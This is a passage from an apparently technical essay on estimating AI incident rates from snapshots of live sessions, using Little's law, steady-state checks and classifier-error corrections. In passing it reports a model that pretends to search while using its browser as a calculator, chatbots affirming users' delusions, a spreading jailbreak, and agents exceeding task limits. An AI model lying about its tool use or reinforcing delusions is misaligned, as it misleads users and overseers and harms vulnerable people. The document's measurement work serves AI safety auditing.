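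The classifier agreed with the language model on 94% of the pairs it had not seen in training. A session of ten requests has nine links, so if each link had an independent 6% chance of error, only about 57% of such sessions would have every link correct. The researchers also read 100 random sessions and, after setting aside four unusually long ones, found that each of the rest had a single objective. This check can reveal sessions that the method wrongly merged, but not ones it wrongly split, because the missing part would be in another session. Nearly half of the sessions contain a single request, and some of those may be fragments.

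How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose every long session in the deployment includes one pause of just over ten minutes, so a ten-minute cut-off splits the session in two. The figures in the table exclude the length of the pause.

| | No split | Pause before the episode | Pause halfway through the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sessions started per hour | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
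| Onsets per hour, all sessions | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Long sessions with an episode | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| All sessions with an episode | 0.119% | 0.118% | 0.137% |

If the pause comes before the episode, 1,200 incidents still begin each hour, but the cumulative incidence for long sessions halves because the number of long sessions doubles. A developer could make its agents look safer just by choosing a shorter cut-off. If the pause falls within the episode, the auditor counts 200 incidents twice. The share of long sessions with an episode returns to 2%, but only because each affected job now appears as two affected sessions.

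The auditor can avoid the double counting by checking whether the problem was already present when the previous piece stopped. This again requires links between the pieces, which the software would ideally record from the start. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes one log for each agent run or conversation, containing the prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its result. An auditor could use such a log to date the onset of problems within the session, but it doesn't record the session's later effects.

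Requests are harder to trace in systems with several agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system with five agents, each of which writes its own log. Tracing a request from one agent to the next requires joining these logs, which would be straightforward if the agents passed a shared trace identifier along with the request. An auditor who treated each agent's log as a session could count one user request as up to five sessions, and one incident as several if it appeared in more than one log.

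### Problems that continue across sessions

Some problems continue across sessions. Suppose a user talks to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and the chatbot affirms the same delusion every day for a week. An auditor would count seven episodes by session but only one by user.

Little's law works with either definition if the duration includes only the time when a snapshot could detect the incident. If 100 such week-long problems begin each day, a snapshot will find about 7.3 of these users in an affected chat. Each problem is visible for 105 minutes, spread over seven 15-minute chats, and dividing 7.3 by 105 minutes gives 100 new problems a day. Dividing by the full week gives about one a day, which is too low because the problem is invisible whenever the user is offline. Dividing by the 15 minutes of a single chat gives 700 a day, which is the number of affected sessions.

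The auditor has to link each user's sessions to know the 105 minutes. The two counts differ even when people have only a few sessions each. The roughly 400,000 coding sessions in Anthropic's later study came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each.

Security investigators have a similar problem when an intruder's path runs through many short sessions, each with its own login. *CUSTOS* (2026), a proposed design for recording such evidence, links the sessions through identifiers in the login and permission records rather than relying on internet addresses, which change. The links lead to an account or a device, but *CUSTOS* cautions that identifying the person behind it takes further evidence. Chatbot auditors have the same difficulty when people share an account or use several.

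### When logs are deleted

A company may delete its logs after a fixed period, which limits how far back an auditor can look. If the deployment keeps logs for 30 minutes, an auditor at noon can still count the 600 episodes and 505,000 sessions that began since 11:30. Dividing the episodes by the sessions gives the correct share of sessions with an episode, 0.119%, provided the deployment is in a steady state and no session has more than one episode. An auditor who used only sessions with both their start and end in the log would miss every long session and report 0.1%.

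Duration estimates suffer more because the longest episodes always appear unfinished. A 30-minute log, for example, cannot contain a whole hour-long episode. Addona and colleagues note that their estimate of the mean duration is undefined if the longest observed case is censored, and that the available fixes introduce bias. In a steady state, the auditor can still estimate the mean from recent onsets, as with a single snapshot, without seeing any long episode from start to finish.

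If there are no past logs, the auditor can follow the episodes in progress after the snapshot. *Product-limit estimators of the gap time distribution of a renewal process* (2010) sets out what each kind of partly observed interval contributes to an estimate. In a steady state, the time remaining in an interval already running when observation starts has density S(u)/μ, the same as the elapsed time in a snapshot. So the auditor can count endings instead of onsets. Of the 217 episodes in progress at noon, 20 end within the next minute, which again gives 1,200 an hour.

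Deleting chat logs causes the most trouble for problems that continue across sessions. Suppose a chatbot has been affirming a user's delusion, and the company erases chats after three days. If the user takes four days off, the next chat in which the chatbot affirms the delusion will look like a new incident.

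## What goes wrong when the system is not in steady state?

Every episode in a snapshot began earlier, when traffic may have been lighter or a different model may have been running. As before, the number in progress is the sum of onsets at each time u before the snapshot, weighted by the chance S(u) that an episode lasts longer than u:

N(t) = ∫ λ(t − u) S(u) du,

which equals the onset rate times the mean duration μ if the rate has been constant. If it hasn't, dividing N by μ gives an average of past onset rates, weighted by S(u)/μ, the density of elapsed durations.

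When the onset rate has been rising or falling in a straight line, this average equals the onset rate at an earlier moment. That moment precedes the snapshot by the mean elapsed duration, which is 27.7 minutes in the invented deployment, so a snapshot at noon would give the onset rate at about 11:32. *The Physics of the Mt/G/∞ Queue*, a 1993 paper on queues with unlimited servers and a changing arrival rate, derives a similar lag for trends that curve, plus a shift in the count. The lag is much longer than the mean duration of 10.8 minutes because durations vary so much. An auditor therefore needs to know the spread of durations as well as their mean when the system is not in steady state.

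### Growth

Suppose onsets grow at a continuous rate r, so that there were fewer of them u weeks ago by a factor of e^(−ru). If durations are exponential, the integral becomes

N = λμ/(1 + rμ),

where λ is the current onset rate. Dividing N by μ therefore understates the incidence by a factor of 1/(1 + rμ).

At 5% growth a week, r is 0.05 per week. The estimate is then too low by only 0.03% for one-hour episodes (1/168 of a week), but by 5% for episodes that last a week on average and by 17% for those that average four weeks. If every episode lasted exactly four weeks, the error would be 9%, because no episodes would remain from more than four weeks earlier, when traffic was lower.

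Growth is therefore a minor concern for problems within a chat. It matters for problems that an auditor counts by user, such as a months-long, growing dependence on a chatbot. If growth has been steady and durations are roughly exponential, the auditor can correct the estimate by multiplying it by 1 + rμ.

### Daily cycles

Traffic that rises and falls over the day causes larger errors. If onsets follow a sine wave with a period of 24 hours, so does the number of episodes in progress, but it swings less and peaks later. Eick, Massey and Whitt (1993), in *Mt/G/∞ Queues with Sinusoidal Arrival Rates*, worked out the formulas, which Green and Kolesar (1998), in *A Note on Approximating Peak Congestion in Mt/G/∞ Queues with Sinusoidal Arrivals*, restate for a daily cycle. For exponential durations with a mean of μ hours, the swing in prevalence, relative to its average, is the swing in onsets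 multiplied by

1/√(1 + (2πμ/24)²).

| Mean duration | Swing, exponential | Lag, exponential | Swing, all equal | Lag, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 1.0 hours | 99.7% | 0.5 hours |
| 3 hours | 79% | 2.5 hours | 97% | 1.5 hours |
| 6 hours | 54% | 3.8 hours | 90% | 3.0 hours |
| 24 hours | 16% | 5.4 hours | 0% | none |

In the last row, episodes that all last exactly 24 hours show no daily cycle, because any snapshot contains one full day of onsets.

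Suppose a different deployment has episodes whose durations are exponentially distributed with a mean of three hours. Onsets average 1,200 an hour, with a peak of 1,800 at 2 p.m. and a low of 600 at 2 a.m. The number of episodes in progress peaks at about 4:30 p.m. The true rate is 1,200 an hour at both 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., but an auditor who divides the number of episodes in progress by three hours will get 909 in the morning and 1,491 in the evening. Two auditors who compared these estimates could easily conclude that something had gone wrong during the day.

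Green and Kolesar conclude that treating the peak as a steady state is safe when the mean duration is an hour or less. The error is then less than 2% for exponential durations, but they warn that it will be larger if the coefficient of variation exceeds 1, as it does in the invented deployment. Their result also covers only the peak. With one-hour exponential episodes and the same daily cycle, the estimate at 8 a.m. would still be 12% too low.

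Dividing by the number of live sessions doesn't remove the cycle. In the invented deployment, long sessions last five hours and have a 2% chance of an episode in the final hour. If 15,000 of them start per hour at 2 p.m. and 5,000 at 2 a.m., the share of live long sessions in an episode ranges from 0.29% shortly after 9 a.m. to 0.52% shortly before 1 a.m. Every session carries the same risk, but more of the live sessions are new in the morning, so a smaller share have reached the fifth hour than late at night.

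### New models

Suppose a new model takes over at 11:30, including in sessions already in progress, and doubles the deployment's onset rate from 20 a minute to 40. The number of episodes in progress will eventually double from 217 to 433, but by 11:40 it has reached only 267. An auditor who divides 267 by the usual mean duration will report about 1,480 onsets an hour, when the actual rate is now 2,400. The count completes 54% of its rise by noon and levels off at 12:30.

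The share of the change that has appeared after a time t equals the share of episodes in a steady-state snapshot that began less than t ago. For exponential durations, this is 63% after one mean duration and 95% after three. The deployment takes 5.5 mean durations to settle fully because the hour-long episodes, though rare, make up most of the episodes a snapshot counts.

### Changes in duration

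Prevalence can also change while the onset rate stays constant. Suppose the developer adds a safety monitor that ends long-session episodes after 30 minutes instead of an hour. The snapshot count falls from 217 to 117, while 1,200 episodes still begin each hour. If the auditor kept using the old mean duration of 10.83 minutes instead of the new one of 5.83, the estimated onset rate would fall to 646 an hour.

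The monitor prevents no incidents, though it does benefit users if harm builds up during an episode. Adding it could even mask an increase in incidents. If long-session onsets rose from 200 to 300 an hour when the developer added the monitor, the count would still fall by 23%, to 167, although the total number of incidents had risen by 8%. Longer agent runs, like the lengthening Claude Code turns described earlier, would raise prevalence without any increase in onsets. An auditor should therefore measure durations again after any change that could affect them.

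### How steady is real AI traffic?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) offers some direct evidence. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, wanted to predict how often a new model would misbehave once released. They drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tool use. After the release, they graded real replies the same way.

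The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes enterprise customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with file attachments, so its main results describe ordinary chats better than agent jobs.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a strong correlation between predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of model and category (r = 0.91 on a log scale), with a median error of a factor of 1.5. It also compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Among disallowed-content categories whose actual rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test did so in 7.

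The results were weaker for GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue (p = 0.66), although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

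They also compared the week-to-week variation in measured rates under one model with the variation between successive models. The median variation was larger under one model than between models, but above the 75th percentile, the variation between models was larger. For example, the rate of hateful content was 11.4 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5, 38.0 under GPT-5.1, 17.8 under GPT-5.2 and 39.0 under GPT-5.4, while the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm stayed between 3.7 and 5.6.

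This suggests that an auditor can't assume a steady state just because the model is the same. But not all of the weekly variation comes from users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) and made other adjustments during the deployments. Chance probably contributed too. The study has about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from 14 weeks, so an average week would contain less than one unsafe reply about self-harm.

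The paper uses "incidence" and "prevalence" interchangeably for the share of replies that show a problem, which is a prevalence measured per reply. The distinction hardly matters for calculator hacking, because each case ends within one reply. But a model that reinforces a user's delusions may do so for many replies in a row, so the measured rate for that category could change from week to week just because conversations became longer.

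### Testing for a steady state

In a steady state, the elapsed and remaining durations of the episodes an audit catches have the same distribution, so an auditor can check for steady state by following those episodes to their end and comparing the two.

If onsets are growing at rate r and durations are exponential with mean μ, the remaining durations average μ but the elapsed durations average only μ/(1 + rμ). The conversion understates incidence by the ratio of these averages, 1 + rμ. For four-week episodes and 5% weekly growth, the averages would be 4 and 3.3 weeks. The auditor would need about 240 episodes for that gap to reach two standard errors.

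A sudden change is easier to detect. If the deployment's onset rate doubled at 11:30, the long-session episodes in a noon snapshot would have lasted 25 minutes on average and have 35 minutes left. But a mismatch between elapsed and remaining time doesn't show whether onsets or durations have changed. If onsets were steady but the developer switched on the 30-minute monitor just after noon, the same episodes would have lasted 30 minutes on average and have 7.5 minutes left.

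Even equal distributions at noon show nothing about the onset rate at 3 a.m., because no episode in the deployment lasts more than an hour. If the onset rate changes slowly over the day, a deployment can pass the test at every hour, within the margin of error, and still have far more incidents by day than by night.

Addona and colleagues describe another check: estimating when episodes began, correcting for those that ended before the survey, and seeing whether the onsets are spread evenly over time. They report that several such checks supported a constant incidence of dementia, but caution that the assumption may fail for infectious diseases. It would probably also fail for the spreading jailbreak mentioned earlier.

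Without dated onsets or follow-up, an auditor can compare the totals from two snapshots. Eick and colleagues note that if episodes begin independently of each other, the number in progress has a Poisson distribution, even when the onset rate varies. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 15 for the deployment. In a steady state, two snapshots more than an hour apart would differ by more than 41 episodes only about one time in 20. The drop from 217 to 117 after the developer added the monitor would be well beyond that.

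### Choosing when to audit

An audit can estimate the average incident rate over a month without a steady state, but only if the auditor chooses the audit times well. In the example with three-hour episodes, a daily snapshot at 8 a.m. would give an average of 909 onsets an hour, however many days the audit ran.

Random timing removes this bias. In a Poisson process, the chance of an event in the next minute is always the same. Wolff (1982) proved in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages* that when observations follow such a process, the share that find a system in a given state approaches the share of time the system spends in that state. An auditor who draws the gaps between snapshots from an exponential distribution can therefore estimate the average number of episodes in progress and divide it by their mean duration to get the incident rate.

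The theorem requires that, at every moment, the timing of later observations be independent of the system's states so far. Wolff calls this lack of anticipation. The condition fails if a developer tightens the filters before an expected audit, or if an auditor takes a snapshot whenever users complain. The observations don't have to follow a Poisson process, however. *On Arrivals That See Time Averages* shows that it is enough for the chance of an observation not to depend on the current state of the system, so observing at one randomly chosen moment each day would also work.

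Wolff also covers a Poisson process whose rate varies. The average of the observations is then weighted towards the times when the rate is high. If the auditor took snapshots at a rate proportional to traffic, the three-hour example would give 1,293 onsets an hour instead of 1,200. The bias can be much worse when traffic comes in bursts. *How nearly do arriving customers see time-average behavior* describes a queue that is usually empty, but that most customers find long because they arrive together.

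The OpenAI study's uniform sample of user messages also gives busy hours more weight, because they contribute more messages. This weighting is appropriate for estimating the share of all messages that get a bad reply, but not for estimating how many episodes are in progress at a typical moment.

Random timing is unbiased but inefficient. In the three-hour example, the average of 20 random snapshots would have a standard error of about 6% from the daily cycle alone. Two snapshots taken 12 hours apart would cancel the cycle exactly, as the 909 at 8 a.m. and the 1,491 at 8 p.m. do. This works with just two snapshots because the example's cycle is a perfect sine wave. Real traffic is less regular and differs between weekdays and weekends, so an auditor would do better to take a snapshot every hour for a week. Choosing a random minute within each hour would make the audits harder to anticipate.

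Over a whole cycle, the average number of episodes in progress equals the average onset rate times the mean duration, whatever the cycle's shape. Wolff's later review covers a form of Little's law that applies in this way to a single observed history. The result requires that the cycle repeat and that the mean duration include every episode that began during it, because episodes that begin at night may last longer. To estimate the share of sessions affected, the auditor should average the numbers of affected and live sessions separately over the cycle, then divide the first average by the second.

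Averaging over a longer period reduces noise but includes older traffic. Williams and colleagues used long windows to cover seasonal variation, and later concluded that the most recent data might have predicted better. Old data can still be useful. Their average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44 when they started from public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic. For an audit, the most recent full week is probably a good compromise.

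### Separating model versions

An average over a period that includes a model release mixes the incident rates of the old and new versions, so the auditor should analyse each version separately. This works only if sessions on the new version have run long enough for incidents to occur.

Suppose a developer replaces the deployment's model at noon with one that misbehaves exactly as often, and each session keeps the model it started with. At 2 p.m., the new model is running all 50,000 live short sessions and the 20,000 long sessions that began after noon. None of those long sessions has reached its fifth hour, so the new model has only the 17 short-session episodes, or 0.024% of its live sessions. The old model has 30,000 long sessions left, all at least two hours old. They have 200 episodes, or 0.67%, which makes the new model look 28 times safer than the old one.

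The auditor could wait until 5 p.m., when the last session on the old model ends and the new model's figures have settled. Before then, the auditor would have to compare sessions of the same type and age. For example, at 2 p.m. the auditor could compare long sessions less than two hours old on each model, but would find no episodes in either group.

### Reconstructing past onsets

If the auditor can date onsets and knows from another source how long episodes last, one snapshot is enough to estimate how the onset rate has changed. To estimate the rate u minutes ago, divide the number of caught episodes that began in that minute by S(u), the probability that an episode lasts longer than u minutes.

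After the release that doubled the deployment's onset rate at 11:30, a noon snapshot contains 100 episodes that began between 11:00 and 11:30 and 193 that began between 11:30 and 11:59. Only a sixth of episodes last longer than a minute, and those all last an hour, so these counts include about a sixth of the episodes that began in each period. Multiplying each count by six and dividing by the length of its period in minutes gives estimates of 20 onsets a minute before the release and 40 after it, with standard errors of 2 and about 3. The snapshot also contains 40 episodes that began in the final minute, which need no correction because none of them has had time to end.

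Epidemiologists have used this approach for diseases that last for decades. Addona and colleagues cite a study that estimated the past incidence of diabetes from patients still alive and historical death rates. That estimate depends on accurate death rates, just as an estimate for an AI system depends on an accurate S(u). If a new monitor were ending episodes early and the auditor assumed that durations had not changed, the estimated onset rate would be too low for every period in which some episodes had already ended.

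The estimates also become less reliable for earlier onsets. If episode lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of three hours, only 5% of the episodes that began nine hours ago are still in progress, so each one found counts as 20 onsets. The deployment's snapshot contains no information about onsets more than an hour old.

When onsets are undated, two snapshots close together can still correct for a trend. The number of episodes in progress changes by the number of onsets minus the number of endings. If durations are exponential, N/μ episodes end per hour, so

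onsets per hour = N/μ + change in N per hour.

In the three-hour example, about 2,730 episodes are in progress at 8 a.m., which gives 909 endings an hour. The count rises by about 291 between 7:30 and 8:30, though chance alone would typically move this change by about 42. Adding the endings and the rise gives the correct rate of 1,200 an hour. Durations in the invented deployment are far from exponential, so the auditor there would have to count the endings directly.

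## How do detection errors and small counts affect the estimate?

So far, we have assumed that the auditor recognises every episode and never mistakes a clean session for an affected one. With 100,000 live sessions to read, a real auditor would need a classifier, probably a language model that checks each transcript for the problem.

Sensitivity is the share of affected sessions that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of clean sessions that it does not flag. Suppose the classifier in the invented deployment has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 195 of the 217 sessions in an episode, plus about 100 of the 99,783 clean ones. The apparent prevalence is therefore 0.295%, while the true prevalence is 0.217%.

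### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let p be the apparent prevalence, P the true one, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flagged sessions are either true detections or false alarms, so

p = Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P).

Solving for P gives

P = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. For the deployment, the correction gives 0.00195/0.899, or 0.217%.

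An auditor who converts the counts for short and long sessions to rates separately should also correct each count for detection errors separately, before dividing by duration. About 50 of the false alarms are in short sessions, which have only 15 true detections. Dividing those 65 flags by one minute gives 3,900 onsets an hour in short sessions, when the true number is 1,000. Weighting each flagged episode by the inverse of its duration magnifies false alarms in the same way.

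### Why specificity matters most

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates the auditor uses. In each row below, the auditor assumes a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| True sensitivity | True specificity | Corrected prevalence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.217% | None |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.193% | 11% too low |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.328% | 51% too high |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity distorts the estimate far more than an error of ten points in sensitivity. There are about 460 clean sessions for every affected one, so even a tiny increase in how often the classifier flags clean sessions adds many false alarms.

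Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses language models to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They show that the relative error of an uncorrected prevalence is about

f/P − (1 − Se + f),

where f is the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. Missed cases can lower the estimate by at most 1 − Se, but f/P has no limit as the problem gets rarer. If both f and P are 0.1%, about half of all flagged items are false alarms. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the deployment it is a third.

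Standard classifier tests can hide this problem. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) warns against validating a detector on data where true cases are common and then using it where they are rare. In a test set where half the transcripts contain an episode, 99.9% of the deployment classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 66% in the live sessions.

### Measuring the error rates

To estimate specificity, the auditor needs many transcripts that humans have confirmed are clean. With 1,000, the classifier would raise about one false alarm, and the uncertainty in that count alone would give the corrected prevalence a standard error of half its value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the corrected prevalence would take about 26,000 clean transcripts. For sensitivity, 100 known episodes are enough to keep the standard error to about 3%.

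Lee and colleagues propose a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. Its small-sample adjustment adds an imaginary error to the calibration data. This is harmless for ordinary benchmarks, but it would double the estimated false-positive rate if there were only one false alarm in 1,000 clean transcripts.

Having humans check the flagged sessions is often easier. Reading all 295 would remove the false alarms and leave 195 true episodes, and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 217. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, similarly applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports that passed an initial filter, 78% of which were true cases. It does so because the correction becomes meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand. The auditor still has to know the sensitivity, which is hard to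 estimate by sampling unflagged sessions. About 22 episodes remain among those 99,705 sessions, so a random thousand would usually contain none. Testing the classifier on known episodes is more practical, as long as they resemble those in the audited sessions.

Some incidents can be detected without a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, counts violations that software can verify and uses a language model to judge only the remaining cases. Because that model flags too many violations, the study also reports a Rogan–Gladen estimate as a sensitivity analysis.

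Another method is prediction-powered inference. Humans label a random sample of sessions, measure how far the classifier overstates prevalence in that sample, and subtract the difference from its figure for the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Suppose humans read 10,000 of the deployment's live sessions and the classifier reads the other 90,000. Their formulas give these standard errors, as a share of the true prevalence:

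| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 21% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 18% |
| Tuned version of prediction-powered inference | 15% |

The classifier adds little here, because the auditor still needs human labels to learn how often the classifier is wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled sessions are a different mix from the unlabelled ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid if the classifier's error rates are the same in both groups, so it suits auditors who deliberately label extra episodes.

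A judge's error rates may be different for a new model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a judge of biology answers had a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) of 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for another. Using the same error rates for two models can make the worse one look better, so Fiedler recommends checking that J is similar for both. That check is too weak for rare problems. If a new model's writing style lowered the judge's specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%, J would fall only from 0.899 to 0.898, but incidents would appear to have risen by half.

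### Problems that take time to recognise

A chatbot's first agreement with a delusion may look like politeness, and become recognisable as a problem only after the chatbot agrees several more times. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the built-in judge of a food-ordering agent. They rate it moderately likely to catch a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, but very unlikely to catch faults that require comparing several turns, such as confirming an outdated order.

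If a problem becomes recognisable only after a delay δ, the duration to use in Little's law is the mean detectable duration, which is the integral of S(u) from δ upwards instead of from zero. Suppose the delay in the deployment is five minutes and detection is otherwise perfect. A snapshot shows 183 episodes, all in long sessions. Episodes in long sessions are detectable for 55 minutes and those in short sessions are never detectable, so the average is 9.17 minutes per onset. Dividing 183 by 9.17 minutes gives the correct rate of 1,200 onsets an hour, whereas dividing by the full mean duration of 10.83 minutes gives 1,015.

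The average has to include a zero for each episode that never becomes recognisable, but the auditor may have no way of knowing about those episodes. Dividing 183 by 55 minutes gives 200 an hour, which is the correct rate for episodes that do become recognisable and may be the only rate the auditor can defend.

The auditor must also avoid correcting for the delay twice. At a random moment, the classifier catches 183 of 217 episodes, so a sensitivity measured on a snapshot would be 85% and would already include the delay. Dividing the detected count by that sensitivity recovers all 217 episodes, which the auditor should then divide by the full duration. Dividing by the detectable duration instead would correct for the delay a second time and give 1,418 onsets an hour, 18% too many.

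### One episode counted as several

A classifier that judges each message separately may miss a few in the middle of an episode, making one incident look like several. If it misses one in ten affected messages at random, an hour-long episode of 240 messages in the deployment will appear as about 22 separate flagged stretches. The share of messages flagged falls by only a tenth, but an auditor who counts each stretch as an incident will report about 5,500 incidents an hour instead of 1,200.

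Splitting an episode into pieces doesn't affect an estimate that divides the prevalence by the true mean duration. It causes errors when the auditor takes durations or onset times from the classifier's output, because the pieces are shorter than the episodes and many seem to have just begun. Requiring three clean messages in a row before closing an episode would reduce the 22 pieces to about 1.2. The ten-message rule suggested earlier would almost eliminate the splitting, but it would also merge real episodes that occur close together.

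False alarms also add up across messages. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean messages at random, it would produce about 18,000 false alarms an hour across the deployment's 18 million hourly messages, and about 70% of clean long sessions would contain at least one false alarm. To estimate the share of sessions with an incident, an auditor therefore needs the classifier's specificity for whole sessions, which can be far lower than its specificity for single messages.

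### Margins of error

The incidence I is the prevalence P divided by the mean duration D, so its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a log scale:

Var(log I) = Var(log P) + Var(log D) − 2 Cov(log P, log D).

The covariance is zero if the two estimates come from independent samples. It is also zero in large samples under Addona and colleagues' follow-up design. It can matter when one sample supplies both estimates and, for example, users who have more episodes also have longer ones.

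Suppose an auditor inspects 10,000 live sessions, makes no detection errors and finds 22 in an episode. The standard error of log P is about 1/√22, or 0.21. If separate data on durations give log D a standard error of 0.3, the combined standard error is

√(0.21² + 0.3²) = 0.37.

Multiplying the standard error of the log estimate by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 2.1 in either direction. With a mean duration of 10.83 minutes, the estimate is about 1,220 onsets an hour, with a 95% interval of about 590 to 2,500. Inspecting ten times as many sessions would reduce the factor only to 1.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from duration.

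Following the same 22 episodes to their end would measure duration poorly. About 20 would be in long sessions and two in short ones, and the estimate depends heavily on those two. The standard error of log D would be about 0.6. Roughly one such sample in six would contain no short episodes, and the auditor would report 220 onsets an hour with no sign that anything was wrong.

If the auditor used the imperfect classifier and measured its specificity on 10,000 confirmed clean transcripts, the factor of 2.1 would grow to about 2.4. If the auditor sampled only 1,000 sessions, the corrected prevalence would be zero or negative about one time in five. The log-scale formula is unreliable for counts below about ten, and an exact Poisson interval is better. For three episodes, the exact interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8.

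### Several episodes from one user

These margins are calculated as if episodes occur independently, but one user might run many agents at once on the same flawed instructions. Suppose ten of the 22 episodes belonged to one user and the other 12 to different people. The standard error of log P would be √(10² + 12)/22, or 0.48, about the same as with four independent episodes. The interval for incidence would then extend by a factor of three in either direction.

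A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling users instead of sessions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of human and AI peer reviews, used the same idea to estimate how often reviewers made similar points. It drew 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping all the comparisons from each paper together. It then drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times. An auditor could do the same with users, also recalculating the mean duration each time. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

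The Canadian dementia survey used a cluster sample. Addona and colleagues acknowledge that their interval does not account for the clustering, so it may be too narrow.

### Audits that find nothing

If the true prevalence is P, the chance of finding no episodes in n independent sessions is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives P ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who finds nothing in 10,000 sessions can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the prevalence is below 0.03%.

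An upper limit of 0.03% still allows many incidents. With 100,000 live sessions, up to 30 episodes could be in progress at once. The maximum number of incidents over a given period depends on how long they last.

| Mean duration | Upper bound on onsets per hour |
|---|---|
| 10.83 minutes | 166 |
| 1 minute | 1,800 |
| 9 seconds | 12,000 |

Clustering weakens the bound. If the 10,000 sessions came from 500 users, and an affected user's sessions were usually all affected, the auditor would effectively have 500 independent observations, and the limit would be 0.6%.

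The bound also assumes that the classifier works. With a specificity of 99.9%, 10,000 clean sessions should produce about ten false alarms, so zero flags would suggest a problem with the audit. In one batch of test conversations with Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, all 100 passed the quality gate, yet human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's written comments had often mentioned such problems, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot help here, because an apparent prevalence of zero gives a corrected figure of zero or less. An auditor could test for such failures by adding some known episodes to the sample.

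The rule of three also applies to tests of the classifier. *Counting the Uncounted* reports a specificity of 1.000, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, based on 174 checked reports. Even if all 174 reports were clean and none raised a false alarm, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.7%. That rate would make little difference when 78% of the reports are true cases, but in the deployment it would produce about 1,700 false alarms.

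Williams and colleagues replace zero counts with a small positive rate, (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of replies. For zero cases in 10,000 replies, this gives 0.005%. This rate lets them compare rates as ratios, but it is not an upper bound, which would be six times higher. They also registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take about 100,000 independent conversations with no cases found, or 200,000 if the audit caught only half of the cases.

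Small experiments often find nothing for the same reason. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested models with tools that failed at random. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a run of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures. None of the 90 runs at the three lowest failure rates contained a failure, so they provide no evidence about how the models would have reacted to one.

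Tests that ask each question once have a similar weakness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid generating so many answers, they sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weighted each answer by how likely the original was to give it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But each estimate applies to one request, so turning it into an incident rate also requires knowing how often users make that request.

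## What do published figures on AI systems say about incidence?

AI companies have published several estimates of how often problems occur in real use. Most are shares of users, messages or conversations, not rates of new incidents. Converting a share of conversations into a daily count of incidents requires little more than the number of conversations started each day. Converting a share of messages or weekly users also requires information about how long problems last, which companies rarely publish.

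### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

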